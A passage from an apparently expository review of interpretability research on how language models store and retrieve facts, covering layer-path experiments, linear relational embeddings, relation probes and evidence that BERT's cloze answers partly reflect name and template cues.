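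How well an intervention works at a given place also depends on how good the intervention is. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness instead of single facts, in Alpaca-7B, a 32-layer model with 1,024 attention heads. They used probes to choose the 16 heads that seemed to represent truthfulness best. These heads worked much better than random ones with a simple intervention, but random heads were often just as good with the best intervention they could find. They also tried 24 heads one at a time, and intervening on any one of five of them worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model.

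If facts behave similarly, a peak such as ROME's at layer 18 of 48 could partly reflect how well ROME suits that layer. However, Wang and Veitch changed attention heads, and truthfulness may be easier to influence from many places than a single fact, such as a tower's location.

A successful edit does establish where the new association is stored. Benz and colleagues edited layer 5 of 32 in a version of Llama 3.1 8B so that it gave Berlin as the capital of Madagascar. When they used the logit lens to read the model's next-word prediction at each layer, "Berlin" did not rank first until layer 23. In this single example, the answer reached the top rank 18 layers above the weights that hold the association.

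### Which layers does one fact need?

Editing a layer's weights shows what that layer can be made to do. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) left the weights unchanged and studied which layers have to process a subject before the model can answer. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers) on 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model. Every prompt had a one-token answer that the model got right, such as "German" for "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

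They first look for the layer after which the subject needs no more processing. They copy the hidden states of the subject's tokens after some layer, unchanged, into all higher layers, and process the other tokens as usual. They call this locking. If the model still answers "German", the answer did not depend on further processing of the subject in the higher layers. The search range ends at the lowest layer that passes this test.

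Next, they look for layers below that point that can be skipped. They use a second prompt with a different answer, whose subject is of the same type and has the same number of tokens, such as one about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. An operation called isolating sends Merkel's hidden states through only the chosen layers, passing each one's output directly to the next. In the skipped layers, the subject's tokens hold the hidden states for Gates, so anything attention reads from those layers is about the wrong person, and a correct answer can't depend on it.

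The search begins with Merkel's starting vectors and always makes the longest jump that preserves the right answer. In the paper's illustration (counting layers from 1), a jump to layer 6 makes the model answer "English", but a jump to layer 5 keeps the answer "German". The next jump goes to layer 9. The search ends when locking the latest state is enough to produce "German". Hochman and colleagues call the result a minimal path because every layer on it is needed for that path to work, though a shorter path may exist.

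The subject's states were sufficient at an average layer of 4.61 in LLaMA and 7.97 in Qwen. The paper counts layers from 0, so this is after about 5.6 of 32 layers and 9.0 of 36. Minimal paths averaged 5.91 steps in LLaMA and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the starting vectors as one step. The subject therefore had to pass through about five layers in LLaMA and seven in Qwen, and no single layer could turn its name into a usable state.

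The paths are less scattered than the paper's title suggests, at least in LLaMA, where two thirds of them skipped no layers and the average path skipped 0.7. In Qwen, 78.6% of paths skipped at least one layer, and the average path skipped 2.0. "Non-contiguous" describes Qwen's paths well, but LLaMA's are mostly unbroken runs of its lowest layers.

Hochman and colleagues then repeated the search without requiring the path to end where the first one did. They found a different path that also gave the right answer for 80.1% of facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. The table gives averages for both searches. Path lengths exclude the starting vectors, and layers are counted from 1.

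| | Layers on the path | Where the path ends |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, first path | 4.9 | 5.6 of 32 |
| LLaMA, alternative path | 8.5 | 14.9 of 32 |
| Qwen, first path | 7.0 | 9.0 of 36 |
| Qwen, alternative path | 9.5 | 19.1 of 36 |

A layer can therefore be necessary for one path but not for recalling the fact. But the alternative paths only have to differ from the first ones and may share layers with them, so they aren't evidence that the model stores two complete copies of each fact. For about a third of prompts, Hochman and colleagues could also join the beginning of the first path to the end of the alternative and still get the right answer, so different sequences of layers can apparently do equivalent work.

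### What a sufficient state contains

The end of a path may not be where "German" is stored. Locking applies only to the subject's tokens, so the MLP sublayers at "is" and the attention heads that read the subject still work as usual and could supply part of the answer. A sufficient state after layer 6 might contain "German", or it might only identify Merkel well enough for the rest of the model to produce the answer.

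Hochman and colleagues tried to separate these by testing whether states along the path could make the model write the subject's name in another prompt. This worked for only 12.9% of first paths in LLaMA and 9.1% in Qwen. They conclude that a model can retrieve a property without first explicitly identifying the subject. However, a state can identify Merkel in a form this test doesn't detect, just as the logit lens can miss a capital that a probe finds.

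The final state is also often not enough by itself. When Hochman and colleagues supplied it to the higher layers but filled all the lower ones with states for the other subject, LLaMA failed on 44.5% of first paths and Qwen on 56.1%. In such cases, processing the later tokens also seems to require information from the subject's lower layers. About 15% of all paths required layer 1 to pass correct information to later tokens, which surprised the researchers because they didn't expect the model to have retrieved the property so early. Perhaps the model uses this information to identify the subject when processing the later tokens.

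### Do the longer paths run in normal use?

The search may miss some paths for two reasons. It makes the longest possible jump each time instead of trying every combination of layers, and it covers only paths that end by the first sufficient layer or by the top of the model. Hochman and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound on redundancy.

But it's uncertain whether the model uses the alternative paths when nobody intervenes. They may be remnants of training that work only when researchers force information through them. Their depth also depended on how Hochman and colleagues filled the skipped layers. When they used copies of the subject's own earlier states instead of another subject's states, the alternative paths in LLaMA ended about four layers higher, but their length barely changed, and the first paths barely changed either. The number of layers a fact needs is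 therefore a firmer result than the depth of the alternative paths.

Hochman and colleagues use the first paths to explain why edits and traces disagree. If the subject has to go through several transformations, an edit can succeed by changing any necessary one, wherever the fact is stored. This is plausible for edits in the lower layers, but it doesn't explain why ROME still works at layer 25 of 28 in GPT-J, unless GPT-J needs far more processing at the subject than LLaMA and Qwen do. The silent directions that Makelov and colleagues describe can explain edits in such high layers, because an edit that uses them can work even if the layer had no role in recall.

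### "Stored in the middle layers"

Guo and colleagues studied the mask-filling model LLaDA and found that small contributions from single layers add up to a large effect, which doesn't fit the claim that each fact has its own middle layer. No single MLP sublayer contributed more than about 3% when they tested it alone. Restoring the MLP outputs of layers 2 to 9 of 32 together at the subject's tokens recovered about 78% of the lost probability, and adding the attention output of layer 1 raised this to 94%.

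The conjecture that any middle MLP sublayer could hold a fact is mostly right for facts inserted by editing, but that doesn't show that training stored a given fact in any particular sublayer.

The evidence supports the weaker claim that, for many facts, the answer depends on what a group of MLP sublayers in the lower and middle part of the model computes at the subject's tokens. Even "middle" overstates how far up these sublayers are, since the peak in GPT-2 XL's traces comes a third of the way up the model, and the subject's states are sufficient after about a sixth of LLaMA's layers and a quarter of Qwen's. Other weights also contribute, including the attention heads in GPT-2 XL that map "iPod" to "Apple". Which weights contribute may also depend on how the question is asked, since *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* finds that different parameters support the same fact in different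 tasks.

To show that layer 18 of 48 alone stores the location of the Space Needle, researchers would have to remove what that layer contributes about the tower and find that the model can no longer place it in Seattle, however they word the question. They would also have to find that the same removal at other layers leaves the answer intact. Neither tracing nor editing tests this, because tracing restores a state and editing adds a new association.

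## Do models represent relations as functions from subject to object?

A model could answer questions about capitals with a separate link for each country, or it could apply one function that takes any country's hidden state and returns its capital. That function would map Ireland's hidden state to "Dublin" and France's to "Paris". Whether models represent a relation this way depends heavily on the relation, and is a separate question from which layers hold the facts.

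### A linear map for each relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the simplest kind of function, mainly in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Let s be the hidden state at the last subject token after some layer, and let o be the state at the answer position after the last layer, which the decoding head turns into a prediction. The model gets from s to o through many non-linear steps. A linear relational embedding (LRE) replaces all of them with one matrix W and one offset b per relation:

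ô = βWs + b

Hernandez and colleagues don't train W on correct answers. They derive it from the model's Jacobian J, a table of slopes that gives how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. With eight example subjects,

W = (J(1) + … + J(8)) / 8

b = average of o(i) − J(i)s(i)

Each example's prompt also contains the other seven as solved cases, which makes the model more likely to answer with, say, a capital.

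The factor β, which is 2.25 for every relation in GPT-J, makes the slopes steeper. It is needed because the computation isn't truly linear. If it were, the slopes would be the same everywhere, and those measured at a few countries would predict exactly how o changes between Ireland and France. For capitals, the actual change was about 4.2 times as large as W predicted. Hernandez and colleagues attribute the underestimate to layer normalization, which removes information about a vector's length.

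Faithfulness, one of two scores for an LRE, is the share of new subjects for which the LRE and the full model rank the same token first. It measures agreement with the model rather than with the truth, but the test includes only facts that GPT-J gets right. When β is 0, the LRE gives every subject the same answer, and average faithfulness is 0.17. The average rises to 0.43 when β is 1 and 0.59 when β is 2.25.

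The causal score comes from running the map backwards. GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". To change the answer to "guitar", the researchers take the final state o′ that the model produces for a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and compute

s̃ = s + W⁺(o′ − o)

Here W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W that keeps only W's strongest directions (68 for capitals), because inverting the weak ones would mostly amplify noise. They replace s with s̃ and count the edit as a success if the model then ranks "guitar" first.

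The table gives results for GPT-J, with layers as the paper numbers them.

| Relation | Distinct objects | Layer, of 28 | Faithfulness | Causal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's largest city | 24 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Country's capital | 24 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Athlete's sport | 5 | 6 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Country's currency | 23 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| City's country | 21 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
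| Star's constellation | 31 | 8 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Company's headquarters | 163 | 6 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Person's father | 968 | 8 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Company's chief executive | 287 | 6 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

Nearly half of the 47 relations in the study have a faithfulness above 0.60, but only seven of the 26 factual relations do. Most of the other relations above 0.60 concern grammar, common sense or stereotypes, such as the comparative form of an adjective (0.98). One of the seven, the university a person attended, is easier to get right because only the object's first token counts and many of the answers begin with "University". The capitals result is strong but rests on few countries, since the dataset has 24 and each LRE uses up eight.

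Linear methods fail most clearly on the relation between a company and its chief executive. GPT-J names the right person for dozens of companies, yet no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried exceeded a faithfulness of 0.06 at any layer. The relations between a person and their father or mother scored almost as low. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a single layer can't reliably encode so many names in linear form, and that the model may combine several layers to produce them.

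The causal score is higher than faithfulness for nearly every relation, partly because the researchers chose the layer and the number of directions that maximized it. Editing is also easier, because it only has to push the subject's state far enough towards the new answer for the rest of the model to produce it, whereas the LRE has to replace the rest of the model's computation. A causal score of 0.89 for a city's country therefore shows that W captures a direction in the subject's state that the model uses, but not that the model computes countries linearly.

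In a prompt like "The capital of Ireland is", the relation comes before the subject, so Ireland's state could already reflect the question. To check this, Hernandez and colleagues applied the same LREs to states from prompts that contained only the subject, and got similar results. Across four wordings of the question about capitals, faithfulness was 0.84 to 0.87. The LREs thus seem to use information about Ireland that the model computes regardless of the question.

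The true answer can sometimes be decoded from a model's representation of the subject even when the model answers wrongly. In one experiment, GPT-J read a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then completed the sentence a third time. Over 11,891 such prompts, the model gave the true answer 2% of the time. The relation's linear relational embedding (LRE), applied to the representation of the subject at its last mention, ranked the true answer first in 54% of cases and among the top three in 71%.

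### A subject's vector as a sum of its attributes

LREs describe how an object can be read from a subject's state, but not why the state should allow it. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, propose a reason, which they prove for a transformer with one layer. Their model learns about N subjects and R relations, and each relation pairs every subject with an attribute at random. In their construction, the subject's vector is a sum with one term for each relation:

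s = M(1)a(1) + … + M(R)a(R)

Here a(r) is a code for the subject's attribute under relation r, and the matrix M(r) puts that code in its own part of the vector.

Suppose there are two relations, capital and language, and four attributes with the codes Dublin (1, 1), Paris (−1, 1), Irish (1, −1) and French (−1, −1). Then

Ireland = (1, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, −1) = (1, 1, 1, −1)

France = (−1, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, −1, −1) = (−1, 1, −1, −1)

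Attention combines the subject's vector with a number that identifies the relation. The MLP sublayer then applies the same operation to every number v in the subject's vector:

g(v) = max(v − p, 0) − max(−v − p, 0)

The penalty p is 0 in the block that the question is about and 2 in the other. Since every v is 1 or −1, the block with p = 0 passes through unchanged and the block with p = 2 becomes 0. Adding the two blocks gives the code of the answer.

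| Question | Subject's vector | After selection | Sum of blocks | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Ireland | (1, 1, 1, −1) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1) | Dublin |
| Language of Ireland | (1, 1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, −1) | (1, −1) | Irish |
| Capital of France | (−1, 1, −1, −1) | (−1, 1, 0, 0) | (−1, 1) | Paris |

When the relation is fixed, the answer is a linear function of the subject's vector. For capitals, the LRE is a matrix that copies the vector's first two numbers and drops the others. If pretrained models arrange their facts similarly, we should expect to find LREs in them.

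This MLP sublayer stores nothing specific to Ireland. In a key-value memory, each fact has its own entry in the MLP weights, so adding a country would require new neurons. Here, adding Kenya requires only a vector that contains the codes for its capital and language. A key-value MLP has to grow in proportion to the number of facts, N × R, while the selector grows only in proportion to R log N, because the facts are stored in the table of subject vectors instead. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of parameters is similar, so the two designs differ mainly in where they store the facts.

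To see whether training finds this arrangement, they trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, vectors of 128 numbers were enough when training could adjust the subjects' vectors, but the model needed 512 when those vectors stayed at their random starting values. Linear maps fitted on some subjects read the attributes of other subjects almost perfectly from the learned vectors, but at chance from the random ones. Because random attributes offer no clues, such as a surname that hints at a language, this result is cleaner than any probe of real facts can give.

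Their best evidence for a selector comes from giving a trained model new facts. They froze all its weights except the subjects' vectors, drew a new set of random facts, and calculated a new vector for each subject so that the existing linear maps would give its new attributes. With no further training, the frozen MLP sublayer reached substantial accuracy on the new facts. An MLP that had stored the old facts as keys and values should have scored at chance, and accuracy was close to chance in the models with random subject vectors.

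A one-layer model with vectors of 48 numbers, too few for 16 relations, answered 59% of questions correctly, and in 84% of its errors it gave a different attribute of the right subject. Pretrained models often make a different kind of error, getting the relation right and the subject wrong. BERT-large did this when it chose IBM as the developer of JDK. So does a language model that confuses one capital with another, the mistake to which Ravfogel and colleagues compare their models' errors. The difference may arise because all the relations in their setting share one pool of attributes. In real text a language is never a capital, so a model can rule out the wrong kind of object more easily.

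If relations are functions, a model should also be able to apply one after another, as in "the mother of the wife of x". Ravfogel and colleagues prove that doing this in a single pass requires a large model. For a chain of k relations, their constructions need either an MLP whose width grows with N × R or vectors whose length grows with R to the power k. When the model writes out each intermediate person, one layer and a short vector are enough, because every step is a new lookup. Their trained models were almost perfectly accurate on chains of up to four relations when they wrote out the steps, but accuracy declined sharply when they didn't.

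The theory leaves out most of what happens in a large model. It treats each subject as one token with its own learned vector, but "Space Needle" spans several tokens, and its meaning must be assembled in the lower layers. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore expect any sum of attributes in a large model to form at intermediate layers. A key-value memory could build that sum. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) suggest this combination in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, with lookups in the early and middle layers filling in the subject's state and the relation then selecting from it. On this view, the theory describes what the MLP sublayers produce rather than how they work, so it is compatible with the evidence that GPT-2 XL depends on those sublayers at the last subject token.

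### Probes of five pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for linear structure in five open models with 16 to 40 layers. They had Claude, Anthropic's model, compile facts about 4,610 people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, and told it to skip any entity it wasn't certain about. For each relation and layer, they trained a linear probe to map the subject's state to the decoding head's row for the object's first token. They tested each probe on new subjects and ranked the object against the whole vocabulary. The scores below are averages over the five models.

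| Category | MRR, starting vectors | MRR, best layer | Hits@1, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Companies | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Buildings | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Programming languages | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Films | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

The layers clearly add something, though the starting vectors already support more than half of the best score in every category.

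The paper places the best layer at roughly 50% to 80% of a model's depth, but only four of the 25 combinations of model and category have their best layer in that range. Sixteen have it later and five earlier. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the last of the 24 layers was best for every category. In Phi-4, the best layer was 12 of 40 for people and 40 of 40 for companies. Scores level off in the upper layers, so small differences can decide which layer scores highest. It is also unclear whether these scores are for the last subject token, as stated in the appendix, or for an average over the subject's tokens, as stated in the table's caption.

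A second test used facts from T-REx, the Wikidata collection behind LAMA, and kept only those for which the model ranked the object's first token among its top three predictions. In three of the models, probes read the average representation of the subject's tokens. Hits@1 was 0.53 to 0.55, compared with 0.14 to 0.18 for always giving the most common answer, and it peaked at about 75% of depth in all three. The researchers seem to have tested only four depths, so this agreement is less precise than it looks. Every best layer listed for a single relation lies exactly a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the way up.

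Ravfogel and colleagues present their result as a correction to Hernandez and colleagues, who they say reported no linear encoding for the decoding head's rows. They attribute the difference to their larger set of facts for each relation and to their training objective, which rewards the probe for matching a row's direction and ignores its length. The amount of data probably matters a great deal, since Hernandez and colleagues also fitted an ordinary linear regression, but on only eight examples, and it did worse than the LRE.

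The two studies also test different claims. An LRE is faithful only if the model's own computation from subject to answer is close to linear, but a trained probe can succeed if any linear map works, whatever the model does with the state. The name of a company's chief executive could therefore be linearly decodable even if the model retrieves it non-linearly. The sets of relations also differed. Ravfogel and colleagues collected the names of people's fathers and mothers, two of the relations on which LREs did worst, but neither is on their final list of 42. They also ran no interventions on the pretrained models, so for these models the selector remains a hypothesis.

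Their late peaks help explain a puzzle in the LRE results. In GPT-J, the LRE for an athlete's sport worked from layer 7 to layer 17 of 28, and then its faithfulness collapsed. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the upper layers erase this information to prepare for predicting the next word. But an LRE consists of slopes, which measure how much the answer changes when the subject's state changes. Once attention has copied the sport to the answer position, changes at the subject have little effect on the answer, so the slopes shrink even if the subject's state still encodes the sport. Trained probes don't depend on slopes, and in other models they often read attributes best near the top, which makes erasure less likely. Hernandez and colleagues also tried prompts in which the object directly follows the name, so that the last subject token is the answer position. In those prompts, faithfulness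 kept rising in the later layers.

### Reading the relation instead of the object

A probe that finds "Dublin" in the model's state at the word "Ireland" detects the object of a relation. Other probes are meant to detect the relation itself, for example whether a sentence is about someone's birthplace or their employer. Finding one doesn't imply finding the other, because the state at "Ireland" may contain "Dublin" before the model has processed any question, and the state at the answer position may encode "capital of" before it contains any capital.

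Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained relation classifiers on four Llama and Qwen models. They showed the model a sentence with blanks for the subject and object, had it write out the completed sentence, and took their measurements just before the object's first token. By then, the model had processed every word that expresses the relation. The classifier received five examples of each of five relations and had to sort new sentences, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

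| What the classifier reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Contribution of each attention head | 91.09% |
| Full state in the attention sublayers | 86.79% |
| Full state in the MLP sublayers | 85.90% |
| Contribution of each attention head from the last subject token only | 64.59% |

The drop in the last row shows that most of the information about the relation comes from words other than the subject. This fits Geva and colleagues' finding that information about the relation and the subject reaches the answer position separately. The subject still gives some information about the relation, presumably because a bridge, for example, is more likely to cross a river than to have an employer.

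In a harder test with 16 relations, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 66.8% and 72.1% across models. For Llama-3.1-8B, F1 ranged from 40% for "part of" to 99% for a star's constellation. In GPT-J, the LRE for constellations had a faithfulness of only 0.41 and a causal score of 0.27. The models differ, but the contrast shows that a relation can be easy to recognize even when its objects are hard to read linearly.

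These classifiers may also rely on words typical of a relation. Popovič and Färber traced the classifiers' decisions to individual tokens and found that only 5% to 8% of errors clearly followed the typical vocabulary of the predicted relation. They conclude that such words are not the main factor, although nearly half of the evidence for a prediction fell on them. In any case, the sentence states the relation, so the model can recognize that "mother of" expresses motherhood without having stored who anyone's mother is.

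These studies don't settle at which layer the relation is easiest to read. Popovič and Färber let the classifier draw on all layers at once, so their results can't identify a best layer. Diera and Scherp found a diffuse signal in GPT-2 and in models with 6 and 32 layers, and the best layer varied by relation, with wide margins of error. The clearest evidence on depth is still Wang and colleagues' swap experiment in Mistral-7B, where the last token's states carried the relation without the subject up to about layer 17 of 32.

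Diera and Scherp tested for direction, which a function requires. "Animal" is a more general term for "dog", but not the reverse. They swapped the words in each pair, along with the label, and ran the same probe again. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.81 for hypernymy (the more general term) and from 0.89 to 0.65 for hyponymy (the more specific one). If the model encoded direction cleanly, accuracy should hardly have changed. Their probe therefore partly detects that two words are related without detecting the direction of the relation.

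*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) compared six word relations in left-to-right, masked and diffusion models, and found more support for the idea that models represent a relation's direction. Words with a one-way relation to a target word, such as more general terms for it, occupied a fairly distinct region of the model's vector space. The models encoded the logical properties of these relations only moderately well, but better than those of two-way relations such as synonymy. The word itself tended to matter more in the left-to-right model, and its context more in the other two.

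An earlier experiment on BERT shows that a relation probe can learn words instead of relations. When the probe had seen one word of each test pair in training, its accuracy at recognizing more general terms was above 0.90. When both words were new, accuracy fell below 0.60, close to chance.

### What makes a relation linearly readable?

The range of LRE scores suggests that some relations are more linear than others. Rohweder and colleagues argue that the subject's state matters more than the relation, and they support this with a readout that never receives the relation. They put a subject into the prompt "Ireland is known for" and calculate Jacobians for other subjects of the same type, here other countries. In the version behind their main result, they apply these to the difference between Ireland's state and each of the others:

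readout = average of J(i)(s − s(i))

The subtraction removes much of what countries have in common. The decoding head then ranks the vocabulary, and the researchers record the rank of the model's own answer when asked for the capital. They did this for 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, an open model. LRE faithfulness in this model was 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for fathers. The typical rank of the answer predicted faithfulness with a rank correlation of 0.74. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when they left out any one type of subject, and the frequency of the answer tokens didn't explain it.

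This is a substantial correlation, but both measures use Jacobians from the same model to predict the same tokens, so anything that makes Jacobians unreliable for a set of names would lower both. To check the readout against something independent, Rohweder and colleagues let the model write freely about each subject and counted how often it mentioned the object. Across 14 relations, this frequency correlated at 0.57 with how often the readout placed the correct object in its top five. How often the model mentions an object evidently doesn't fully explain the readout's success, because the model mentioned the capital for only 29% of countries, although the LRE for capitals is among the most faithful.

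The number of subjects that share an object also matters. Each chief executive or parent is the object for about one subject, and the LREs for these relations did 26 to 38 percentage points worse than the readout predicted. For the continent of a landmark, where 189 subjects share an object on average, the LRE did 24 points better than predicted. A map can choose among a handful of continents with much less information than it needs to pick one name from hundreds.

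Popovič and Färber found a similar pattern for reading the relation. Their classifiers were less precise for relations with many distinct objects in Wikidata. They were also less precise when the same two entities were often linked by several relations, which could make the relations overlap in the model's hidden states. Precision was higher when the example sentences resembled one another and when the classifier relied on fewer attention heads. These are correlations across 16 relations, and the researchers say they can't separate the possible causes.

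How a relation is worded may matter more than the tests on GPT-J suggested. Rohweder and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Valer and colleagues, which used a different probe and found that linearity varies with the phrasing of the relation as well as with the model and layer.

According to Rohweder and colleagues' summary, Merullo and colleagues (2025) traced part of the variation in faithfulness to the training data, finding that LREs are more faithful for subjects and objects that often appear together there. Frequent pairing could make the object more prominent in the subject's state, which would connect this finding to the readout's success. It would also strengthen a bare association between the two names, so a high faithfulness score could reflect either that association or knowledge of the relation.

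## Could word co-occurrence explain what the probes find?

Texts about Ireland often mention Dublin, and the words "the capital of" usually appear with the name of a capital. A model that had learned only these two patterns could still complete "The capital of Ireland is" correctly. Much of what probes and cloze prompts find may likewise come from the model linking words that appear together and guessing from names and sentence frames, without representing the relation.

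Stated precisely, the rival explanation gives each candidate object the score

score(object) = f(subject, object) + g(frame, object)

Here f measures how strongly the subject's name alone suggests the object, and g measures how strongly the rest of the sentence alone suggests it. For example, "Ireland" favours "Dublin", "Irish" and "Guinness", while "The capital of __ is" favours "Dublin", "Paris" and "Lima", so only "Dublin" scores high on both.

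Such a model must fail on some sets of facts. Suppose Ann was born in London and died in Paris, while Ben was born in Paris and died in London. Changing "was born in" to "died in" has to switch the model's answer from London to Paris for Ann, and from Paris to London for Ben. But the change affects only g, which is the same for both people, so no choice of numbers gets all four answers right. A model that does must have a term that depends on the subject and the relation together, which is the minimum needed to represent a relation.

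The best-known evidence for the rival explanation comes from BERT and similar models released between 2018 and 2020.

### Guessing from the name

BERT-base correctly predicts French as the native language of the French actor Jean Marais, but it predicts Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, who is also a French actor. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) suspected that BERT was basing its predictions on how the names sound, and measured how much of its LAMA score depends on such clues.

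They removed questions in two steps. First, they deleted every fact whose object is part of the subject's name, as with Apple and the Apple Watch. This removed 12% of the facts, including 81% of those about manufacturers. Second, for questions about people's languages, nationalities, and places of birth and death, they gave BERT each part of the person's name in a prompt such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: __". They deleted the question if its correct answer was among BERT's top three predictions. The scores below are P@1 in percent, for T-REx and Google-RE combined.

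| | All questions | After the first step | After both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 29.2 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| BERT-large | 30.6 | 24.6 | 23.0 |
| BERT-base with entity vectors | 29.1 | 29.2 | 28.2 |

The drop for BERT would mean little by itself, because deleting easy questions lowers almost any score. For the version in the last row, Poerner and colleagues replaced the name with a single vector for the person or thing, learned separately from Wikipedia. BERT then had no access to the spelling, and deleting the questions hardly changed its score. The deleted questions were therefore easy mainly because of the names.

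BERT-base's score on the remaining questions is about 69% of its score on the full set. Guessing from names therefore doesn't explain most of its performance, although other kinds of guessing might.

These clues weaken one of the four tests for a relation, which is whether a readout works for subjects it was not trained on. A probe that has learned which names sound Italian will also do well on Italians who were not in its training data. A country's name can also reveal its capital, as with Tunisia and Tunis or Algeria and Algiers.

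### Guessing from the template

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, looked at the other term, g. In LAMA, always answering with a relation's most common object is correct for 22% of prompts on average. They built a second set of Wikidata facts, WIKI-UNI, which has the same 41 relations, but every object of a relation appears equally often. In WIKI-UNI, always answering with the same object for a relation is correct for only 1.7% of prompts.

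BERT-large's P@1 fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI, but the word it predicted most often for a relation made up only slightly less of its answers, 27% compared with 31% on LAMA. Cao and colleagues also hid the subject, leaving prompts such as "__ was born in __". For more than half of the relations, the model's predictions without a subject had a correlation above 0.6 with the distribution of its answers when the subject was present. They conclude that BERT mostly guesses from a distribution set by the template, with moderate guidance from the subject.

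The template clearly inflates BERT's LAMA score, but the same numbers suggest that BERT also gets some information from the subject. BERT beats the strategy of always giving the most common object by 8 points on LAMA and by 15 on WIKI-UNI. WIKI-UNI also contains more rare objects, which BERT probably knows less about.

Part of the steep climb that Wallat and colleagues found at the mask after layer 8 of 12 may show where BERT arrives at a word that is likely for the template. Running the decoding heads on WIKI-UNI would show how much of the climb remains.

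Cao and colleagues also offer a different explanation for the success of better prompts. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) raised BERT's LAMA score from 31.1% to 39.6% with new prompts and treated the higher score as a tighter lower bound on the model's knowledge. But some of the best prompts express the wrong relation. For the place where someone worked, "x used to work in y" scored 11.0%, while "x was born in y" scored 40.3%. The cities that BERT tends to predict after "was born in" probably just happen to match the test's answers. People often work where they were born, but that can hardly explain a nearly fourfold difference.

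Solved examples in the prompt had a similarly limited effect. Adding "Obama was born in Hawaii" helped BERT predict the right kind of object, but not the correct one among objects of that kind.

### Changing the wording

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a collection of 328 templates for 38 relations, to test whether a model gives the same answer when a prompt is paraphrased. Dai and colleagues later used the same collection. The consistency results cover the 31 relations for which each subject has only one correct object. BERT had to choose only among the relation's objects, which makes the task easier than LAMA.

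BERT-large gave the same answer to two rewordings of a question 61.1% of the time. The rate was 92% for questions about capitals but 44% for questions about owners. In one example, it correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with "Amsterdam", but completed "Adriaan Pauw is native to" with "Madagascar".

How many facts BERT-large knows therefore depends on how strictly we count. It answers 65.7% correctly with at least one template, 48.1% with LAMA's original template and 29.5% with every template. Always giving the most common object would score 23.1% on the strictest measure, because that answer doesn't change with the template. BERT-large scores only about six points higher. The loosest measure overstates what the model knows, since a model with eight or nine chances per fact will sometimes guess right.

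Elazar and colleagues also examined BERT's last-layer hidden states at the mask token. The states clustered by template, not by subject, even for capitals, where BERT-large's answers rarely depended on the template. Whatever determines an answer such as "Dublin" must therefore account for only a small part of the variation among these states, so the similarity between two whole states is a poor guide to whether they hold the same fact.

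Some of the inconsistency seems to come from difficulty retrieving facts that BERT has stored. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base further on three relations and penalized it for changing its predictions when a prompt was reworded. On 25 other relations, whose facts were not included in this training, consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0% and accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%. However, consistency reached 60.9% without the penalty, so nearly half of the consistency gain came from extra training on templates.

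### "Not", and other distractions

Changing the meaning of a prompt should change the answer. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, added "not" to LAMA's prompts. BERT-large completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". BERT-large's top prediction was the same with and without "not" in 45% of cases for relations in which many subjects share an object, and in 23% for one-to-one relations, such as capitals.

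In most groups of relations, replacing the subject changed BERT's ranking of the vocabulary more than adding "not" did. BERT's predictions therefore depended on the subject but were largely unaffected by the word that reversed the sentence's meaning.

It is less clear what this shows about stored facts. A sentence such as "The theory of relativity was not developed by __" has many true completions, and BERT learned to predict likely words, whether or not they make the sentence true. It could have stored the link between relativity and Einstein and still handle "not" badly.

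To test whether BERT could learn negation from text alone, Kassner and Schütze trained BERT-base from scratch on an artificial language. Its sentences had the form "x is good" or "x is not bad", for 200 subjects and ten pairs of opposite adjectives. For 30% of the subjects, the training text contained only the positive or only the negative sentences, and the model had to infer the others. It reached 90% accuracy on sentences it had seen and 20% on new ones. After fine-tuning to label sentences as true or false, it classified the new ones perfectly. So the architecture can handle "not", but the model didn't learn to do so by predicting masked words.

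Their second experiment used only questions that BERT-large had answered correctly. They put a misleading word followed by a question mark before each one and measured how many percentage points P@1 fell from 100%.

| Misleading word | Example | One-to-one | Many-to-one | Birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Dinosaurs? Munich is located in __ | 12.7 | 22.1 | 11.7 |
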